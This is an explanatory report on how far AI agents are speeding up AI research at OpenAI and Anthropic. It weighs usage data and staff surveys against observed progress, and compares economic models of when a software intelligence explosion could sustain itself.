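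By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days, although the chips cost OpenAI less. These totals count agents' failed work the same as their successful work.

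OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every type had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This fits the evidence that AI lags in research taste. However, OpenAI measured the output in tokens, and a decision to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than the project's code. Planning would therefore look small even if AI did a good deal of it.

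The need for human technical support seems to have become less of a bottleneck for researchers at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that received those requests instead.

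The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of coding agents, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly. The count doesn't separate the effect of faster coding from that of additional chips.

### How much faster people think they work

The bottleneck should also show up as a gap between uplift, the factor by which AI raises individuals' output, and the company's overall progress. Uplift is hard to measure because people are poor judges of it. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by about 20%. The slowdown is out of date because the tools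 were from early 2025, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

Respondents to a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The developers in METR's trial had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure by the same factor gives about 2.7, though nobody knows whether people who have used AI for longer misjudge their speed by the same amount.

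Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat below four, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, which covered only projects they would have worked on even without AI. That restriction is easy to forget because people also use AI for work they would otherwise never have started.

For example, suppose a project that used to take an engineer five days takes two with AI. The engineer spends the other three days of the week building tools that would have taken 15 days by hand. Measured by how long the work would have taken without AI, the engineer has done 20 days of work in five, a fourfold gain. But the project went only 2.5 times faster, and the tools were presumably worth less than 15 days of an engineer's time, or someone would already have built them. Similarly, the 800 fixes that would have taken a person four years didn't save Anthropic four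 years of labour, because nobody was going to spend four years on them.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress. This doesn't contradict the poll, even if every respondent was right. In the CES formula with equal weights on labour and compute, four times as much research labour makes progress twice as fast at σ = 1 and 1.6 times as fast at σ = 0.5. If the true uplift was 2.7, progress would be about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. Employees could therefore feel that their company had been transformed while its models improved only moderately faster than before.

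### Code and finished software

Ordinary software offers a comparison, because companies can release it without training a model. Developers have been writing more of it. GitHub, a platform that hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, according to figures cited by Anthropic. By the middle of 2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average. Many commits never reach a user, so these figures measure activity rather than finished products.

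Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Amdahl's law can explain a gap of this size between coding and releases without any unusual obstacle. If coding used to make up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole release becomes 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the work would include deciding what to build, testing it, and agreeing with colleagues that it is ready.

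The result for downloads is harder to explain this way. If users had wanted the extra releases as much as the earlier ones, downloads should also have risen by about 30%. But users have limited time for new software, while a laboratory has no such limit on how many improvements to an algorithm it can use.

### Why final output rises less

Human review has the most direct support as an explanation, since Anthropic itself reports the problem. This bottleneck may also be the easiest to remove. For a year, Anthropic's staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, and many of them think its code is now about as good as their colleagues', though not all agree. As the code improves, a company loses less by checking it lightly. But with lighter checks, people may stop understanding their own systems. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I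 have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Review would be a much harder limit if AI were reliable only on short tasks, as Ramez Naam's reading of OpenAI's chart of its research tasks suggests. On his reading, the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability has stayed at about 15 minutes. If researchers handed over only tasks of that length, and agents took as long over them as people do, the 3.1 workdays of agent time per researcher would cover 99 tasks a day. Checking each for five minutes would fill the researcher's whole day. Since researchers do other work too, they must be handing over longer tasks, checking less, or leaving much of the checking to AI.

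OpenAI's account of its agents is more favourable. It found that their success rates generally rose between January and July across tasks of several lengths. Both accounts can be true. If success on two-hour tasks rises from 40% to 60% while success on 15-minute tasks stays at 80%, the agents have become more useful, but their 80% horizon hasn't moved. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks, but it regards the figures as consistent with a widespread impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. That impression is weaker evidence than the success rates, because similar impressions misled the developers in METR's trial.

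Scarce compute can't explain the gap in general, because the gap also appears in ordinary software, where a release takes no experimental compute. It could still matter a great deal in AI research. OpenAI says compute limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

An episode in August 2026 gives some idea of the demand for OpenAI's chips. After early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the allocation of reinforcement learning chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

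Researchers evidently had other work ready for nearly all the chips that became free. Scarce compute would explain this, but a laboratory that has already paid for its chips gains little by leaving them idle, so it would probably fill them even with experiments of doubtful value. To find out whether compute was holding research back, OpenAI would have to know how much it lost by running the second-best experiments instead of the best.

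A third possibility is that much of the extra output has little value. People normally do the most valuable work first, so the projects they add when AI lets them do more are less valuable. This would explain why the amount of code grows faster than progress even where nobody is waiting for a reviewer or a chip. It would also make the gap less worrying, because the laboratory still gets its most important work done faster. The remaining gain depends on how quickly the good projects run out, as in the apple-picking model.

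The gap might also close with time. A new algorithm reaches users only after a series of trials and a final training run, which can take months. At Anthropic, AI led less than 1% of research work as late as February 2026, and at OpenAI, agents worked fewer hours than people until June. Models released in September 2026 probably owe most of their improvement to work done before these changes. A twofold acceleration could therefore still come in 2027, even though none has appeared so far.

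Delay is the most convenient of these explanations for anyone who expects rapid acceleration, because they can use it to excuse the lack of results. But if delay is the reason, gains should appear first in small-scale trials and then, within perhaps a year, in released models. If AI keeps doing more of the work for another year and the pace of progress hardly changes, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

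### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Several of the 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would help, especially in combination. The table matches them to the explanations.

| Explanation | What a company should see | Useful measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Staff spend a growing share of their time checking AI's work | Time-tracking by activity; defects at each level of review |
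| Scarce compute | Finished experiments wait for chips while reviewers have time to spare | Compute used for each research activity; staff time spent waiting |
| Low-value output | Code and experiments multiply, but algorithms improve no faster | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance |
| Delay | Algorithms improve faster in trials, and released models follow later | The same fall, measured separately for trials and released models |

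Tracking how researchers spend their time would reveal the most about people. The proposal is for software to record this automatically, which would avoid relying on researchers' memory but raise privacy concerns. An increase in time spent reviewing isn't enough to show that review is a bottleneck, since researchers whose other work has disappeared might just be reviewing more thoroughly.

A company could track the defect rate of AI-generated code and analysis, and compare work that people checked closely with work they barely looked at. If close checking prevents few defects, the company can safely do less of it, which largely removes the bottleneck. If it prevents many, the company must keep checking closely or accept worse research. People tend to check risky work more closely, so the comparison is fair only if the company picks at random which outputs to check closely.

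Figures for compute are harder to interpret. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats a shift of compute towards internal inference as a sign of automation. But that shift also leaves fewer chips for experiments, so it could mean either that AI labour is replacing people or that it is displacing the experiments it is supposed to speed up. The randomised compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose could distinguish between the two.

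The number of researchers is also ambiguous. The proposal treats a falling headcount as a sign of more automation. But if people do the tasks that limit progress, a company has more reason to hire them as its AI improves, and headcount and automation would rise together. Pay might be more informative, because a company that needs more people with good judgement should offer them higher salaries. The proposal also suggests tracking pay, because useful AI tools could widen the gap between the most and least productive researchers.

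The most useful figures would measure results, as algorithmic efficiency does directly. Cunningham and colleagues list its growth rate inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. Counting advances avoids the problem with counting lines of code, but only if people can agree on what qualifies as an advance and who made it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that measures such as benchmark scores, efficiency gains and staff opinions lag behind the automation they are meant to track, and that it is unclear what value should cause concern. If progress is about to speed up, a measure that takes a year to collect would come too late to give warning. The lag matters less for explaining why progress has been slower than the growth in code.

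Outside researchers have begun to check the companies' own assessments. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be correct.

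METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, using extensive access to internal evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

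## Models that combine the human limit and the compute limit

AI can do only some of the tasks in today's laboratories, and the laboratories have a limited number of chips to run it on. The ceiling set by human-only tasks, however, assumes unlimited AI labour, and the compute argument usually assumes that AI can do all the research labour. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, models a laboratory with both limits in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

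### Spreading a fixed number of chips over more tasks

In the model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α. A fixed stock of inference compute runs the AI researchers, and efficiency is the amount of work each chip does on the tasks within AI's reach. Multiplying the two gives the supply of AI labour, X. The laboratory divides its people L and its AI labour among the tasks so as to get the most research R:

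$$R = \left[\alpha^{1/\sigma}X^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here σ measures how easily work on one task replaces work on another. The formula holds until α reaches X/(L + X). Beyond that point, spreading the chips across every task AI can do would give each of those tasks less work than people give each of the others, and research equals L + X.

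In the table, the human staff is set to 1 and σ to 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. AI labour of 10 then does as much work as ten times the human staff would.

| AI labour | 50% of tasks automated | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 33 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 52 | 515 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 62 | 2,170 |

Raising the automated share from 80% to 95% adds only 11% to research when AI labour is 10, but multiplies research by about ten when AI labour is 1,000. In the 50% column, the tasks left to people limit research almost from the start, so a hundredfold increase in AI labour adds only about a third to research.

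The top row levels off because the chips are divided among too many tasks. At 95% automation, if people worked only on the tasks AI can't do, each of those tasks would get 20 units of work and each automated task would get about 10.5. The laboratory does better if people spend 45% of their time on tasks that AI could also do, so that every task gets 11 units.

At 80% automation, a laboratory with AI labour of 10 speeds up its research by 56% if it doubles its AI labour and by 11% if it halves the human-only share. With AI labour of 1,000, doubling AI labour speeds up research by 6%, while halving the human-only share makes it four times faster. The same advance in AI capability can therefore help a laboratory with plenty of chips much more than one that is short of them.

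Tadepalli assumes that people move freely to the remaining tasks. *GATE* (2025), the Epoch AI economic model that supplies his value of σ, lets users choose between this assumption and the opposite extreme, that workers leave the workforce when AI takes over their tasks. With unlimited AI labour and 80% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 62 if people can move and 12 if they can't. A laboratory would fall between these ceilings if some of its programmers couldn't switch to choosing research directions.

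### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

The table describes a laboratory at one moment. To study acceleration, Tadepalli assumes that each 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. Combining this with the idea-production equation, he finds that a software intelligence explosion requires both

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

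The expression on the left gives the efficiency returns, or how many times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The expression on the right gives the capability returns, or how many times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in research. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, AI labour accumulates on the tasks AI can already do, and the tasks left to people limit progress. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so a laboratory with AI labour of 10 can't get past 11 in the table even if AI learns to do everything. Meeting only one condition can still accelerate progress until the other limit takes effect.

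The conditions don't include the number of chips or the number of people. More chips make research faster at any given moment, but they don't make the acceleration sustain itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model. He divides the extra research productivity from a small gain in capability by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. He counts only the part of the productivity gain that survives the whole development process, so slow human review and a shortage of experiments both lower the ratio.

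In Burtsev's model, the time it takes to build a successor also limits how fast AI can improve. If the ratio is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, the effect of a gain can't double faster than about every ten months, however much research the laboratory does. He also shows that an industry can pass the threshold even if no single company does. If each of two laboratories has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold.

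### From time horizons to an automated share

To check his conditions against data, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human-only share is shrinking. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so he infers the rate from time horizons.

1. He ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
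2. He weights tasks by length, so a ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks.
3. He assumes that, among longer tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T to the power −k. He estimates k at 1.31, which means that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.
4. He counts only the 46% of time-horizon growth that he attributes to better algorithms, using results from Whitfill and colleagues, because an explosion on fixed hardware gets no help from larger training runs.

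In the METR data he uses, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

This is well above 1, but the evidence for k is thin. Tadepalli estimates it from 96 of METR's test tasks. Only 15 of them take people longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5 hours. He then applies the same pattern to projects that take months. If he starts the fit at one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. If tasks also can't replace one another at all (σ = 0), capability returns fall to about 0.5.

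Time horizons on test tasks may also be weak evidence about real research. If the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks has stayed flat, as Ramez Naam believes, Tadepalli's method implies that the human-only share isn't shrinking and capability returns are zero. The three-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues cite would instead give capability returns of about 5.

### How close the efficiency condition is

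Efficiency returns are much nearer the threshold. They are the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in staff. For efficiency growth, Tadepalli averages four estimates of how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance, giving a weight of one half to the estimate based on inference and one sixth to each of the others.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Efficiency returns if used alone |
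|---|---|---|
| Running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

The model uses the cost of running AI rather than training it, and only the top row measures that cost. But that estimate comes from the prices of a small set of open models over about a year and a half, while the other estimates cover roughly a decade each.

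Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

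The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to span the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. He stresses that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is probably the tighter limit is more robust, because it depends only on which of the two numbers is lower.

Based on that finding, he suggests that governments wanting to slow AI progress should limit efficiency before capability. In the model, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% from the central estimate would rule out an explosion. That margin is smaller than the error in any of the data, so it is better evidence of how uncertain the forecast is than of how strict a rule would have to be.

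The model's most important omission is experimental compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges may be one of the biggest bottlenecks. All the chips in the model run AI researchers, whose ideas need no testing. He also treats AI that outperforms the best people at a task as more efficient at it, so superhuman research taste can't make an explosion possible on its own, as it can in some other forecasts.

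### How much each model has to help with the next

Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute by combining it with human and AI labour into a single quantity, research effort. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here r is again the returns to research, e is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and c is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. Capability means a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

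They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, because doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the score. The condition then requires e to be above about 0.15, which means one extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. That raises algorithmic efficiency by about 15%, which is just enough to add another point.

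The actual effect appears to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the uplift AI gave researchers rose from none to fourfold between the two releases, research effort grew by about 9% per point. Growth of 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold uplift.

Each input could be misleading. The fourfold uplift comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It is also for Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are measured to Opus 4.8. Finally, the uplift covers only labour. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights and σ is 1, a fourfold increase in labour only doubles research effort, and the figure drops to about 4% per point.

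However, an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase in the gain per point. If uplift had doubled over the last four points alone, the current figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The value of r depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates vary widely. The table keeps the other inputs the same.

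| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis of the estimate | Required rise in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, the value they use | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, a higher estimate | 7% |

The highest estimate puts the threshold below 9%, which reverses the conclusion, while the lowest puts it far above 9%. The calculation is therefore better for tracking change than for judging whether self-sustaining acceleration has already begun.

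The value of c has a related weakness, because it rests on the assumption that better algorithms are equivalent to more training compute. If many of these algorithms help only in larger runs, a laboratory that can't enlarge its runs will gain less than would be expected from a value of 6.5.

### AI researchers and experiments on the same chips

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating e from company spending. If a company divides its budget efficiently, e equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of smarter AI researchers relative to more of them. They estimate that a one-point gain on the index is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If running AI takes a tenth of research spending, each point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort.

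By this method, e can exceed 0.15 only if AI researchers account for more than half of all research spending, and at the lower estimate e can't exceed 0.15. The method depends on old figures from two separate studies, and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on spending. But it gives a reason to watch how much of a laboratory's compute is used to run AI researchers.

At OpenAI, the share of research compute spent on internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but this growth rate doesn't show how large the share is now. It must have started at 1% or less, because otherwise it would now exceed 100%. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect experiments, whereas growth from 0.5% to 50% would take half the chips. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights and σ between them is 1, losing half the experimental chips slows research by 29%, before counting the labour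 the AIs add.

The best way to divide chips between AI researchers and experiments depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments. Suppose AI does all the research labour and an equal split is best. Then suppose AI researchers become 100 times as efficient, while experiments need as much compute as before.

| σ between labour and experimental compute | Best share of chips for AI researchers |
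|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 99% |

If labour and experiments are complements, a laboratory with much more efficient AI researchers should run them on fewer chips and use the rest for experiments, so efficiency gains help partly by freeing compute. If the two are substitutes, the laboratory should instead move chips from experiments to the AI researchers and replace most of its experiments with their thinking.

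OpenAI's growing share is not evidence that research labour and experiments are substitutes. AI learned to do many more coding tasks over the same period, and a laboratory would want to run more AI for that reason at any value of σ. A falling share would be more informative. If AI already did nearly all the research labour and kept getting cheaper to run, a shift of chips back to experiments would suggest that experiments had become the limit.

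A company can also run AI researchers on chips that would otherwise serve its customers. This avoids taking chips from experiments, but it reduces the revenue that pays for future chips. Tadepalli's model leaves out these choices by giving AI researchers their own fixed stock of chips.

### Simulating the years after full automation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that AI already does all the research labour and has increased it 900-fold, as in Forethought's interviews with AI researchers. They also assume that experimental compute stays fixed, that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is 1, and that research never pauses for human decisions.

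They estimate that this would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster than in recent years, with a median of 8. The pace after that depends on the returns to research, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. The returns then fall steadily and reach zero when software hits its physical limits, after improving by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶.

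They find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress means the amount made in a year at the recent pace, half of which came from more compute. Since compute is fixed in the simulation, making three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

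The initial jump explains most of this result. In the range Davidson and Houlden use, the jump alone has a 60% chance of exceeding sixfold and a 17% chance of exceeding the twentyfold needed for ten years. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%. Progress speeds up in some runs and slows down in others, but the overall probabilities are almost the same as if the pace stayed constant after the initial jump.

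The key assumption is therefore the size of the jump, which depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.7, the manufacturing figure, research can't exceed about five times today's pace, so the sixfold pace would be impossible unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need. Davidson and Houlden support their range with surveys of AI researchers, which gave higher values, and with a formula that already assumes σ = 1 and gives 15. They chose a lower median because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

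Partial automation is only a small part of the simulation. In one variant, AI's contribution starts at 10% and rises to its full value over five years. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year is 59% in this variant, and the chance of more than ten years rises to 32%, mainly because the variant starts further from the physical limits and uses higher returns. But AI's contribution follows a set schedule, so a few hard-to-automate tasks can't slow its growth.

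### Why the models disagree

The models differ in which inputs they allow to run short.

| Model | Experimental compute | Partial automation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Left out | People always keep some tasks, but their share shrinks | Both conditions hold in 49% of draws |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Part of research effort, weighted by spending | Included in the measured effect of AI on research | About 9% more research effort per point, against a threshold of 15% |
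| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed, with σ = 1 | Mainly after full automation | About a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one |
| *GATE* | Divides compute between training and running AI; software research is a separate investment | The share of tasks automated rises with both uses of compute | Scenarios that depend on the user's settings |
| AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model | Runs short once AI does all the coding | Coding and research taste improve separately | Fast acceleration usually requires a taste-only singularity |

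*GATE* is the least comparable of these models because its compute can grow through investment as AI makes the economy richer. It also treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity and ignores how improvements vary with scale, as its developers acknowledge. The AI Futures model comes closest to including both limits, but it lets AI get around them through better research taste.

The calculation below adds experimental compute to Tadepalli's table to show how much that compute matters. It treats his research output as the labour available to a laboratory that can run no more experiments than today, and gives labour and experiments equal weight.

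| AI labour and automated share | Research labour | Pace of progress if σ between labour and experiments is 1 | Pace if σ is 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 80% | 9.9 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 and 95% | 11 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 and 80% | 52 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 and 95% | 515 | 23 | 4.6 |

With plenty of AI labour, going from 80% to 95% automation makes research labour ten times more abundant. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experiments is 1, this makes progress about three times faster. If σ is 0.71, progress is only about 30% faster, because experiments have become the main limit. The last human-only tasks can therefore be decisive only if experiments are not the main limit.

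Estimates of returns also depend on how much past progress is credited to researchers and how much to the extra chips they were given for experiments. Tadepalli gets efficiency returns of 1.07 by crediting all of it to the growth in staff. If experimental compute also counts, with a weight of two thirds, research effort has grown faster and the returns fall to 0.8. In an explosion with a fixed number of experiments and σ at 1, only the third of research effort that comes from labour can still grow, so the returns fall further, to 0.27.

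Davidson and Houlden face the same problem. To allow for compute that no longer grows, they lower their estimate of returns by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, and further reductions bring it to 1.2. Their formula gives labour and compute equal weight, so if experimental compute had grown as fast as staff in the past, the estimate should be halved instead, and the final figure would be about 0.8. They justify the smaller cut partly by arguing that near-frontier experiments matter most and haven't become more numerous. But that argument makes a σ of 1 harder to defend, because Whitfill and Wu found that labour and compute were strong complements when they counted near-frontier experiments.

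If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for AI labour, Tadepalli's adjusted returns stay at 0.8 instead of dropping to 0.27. They would still have to rise by a quarter to reach the threshold of 1.
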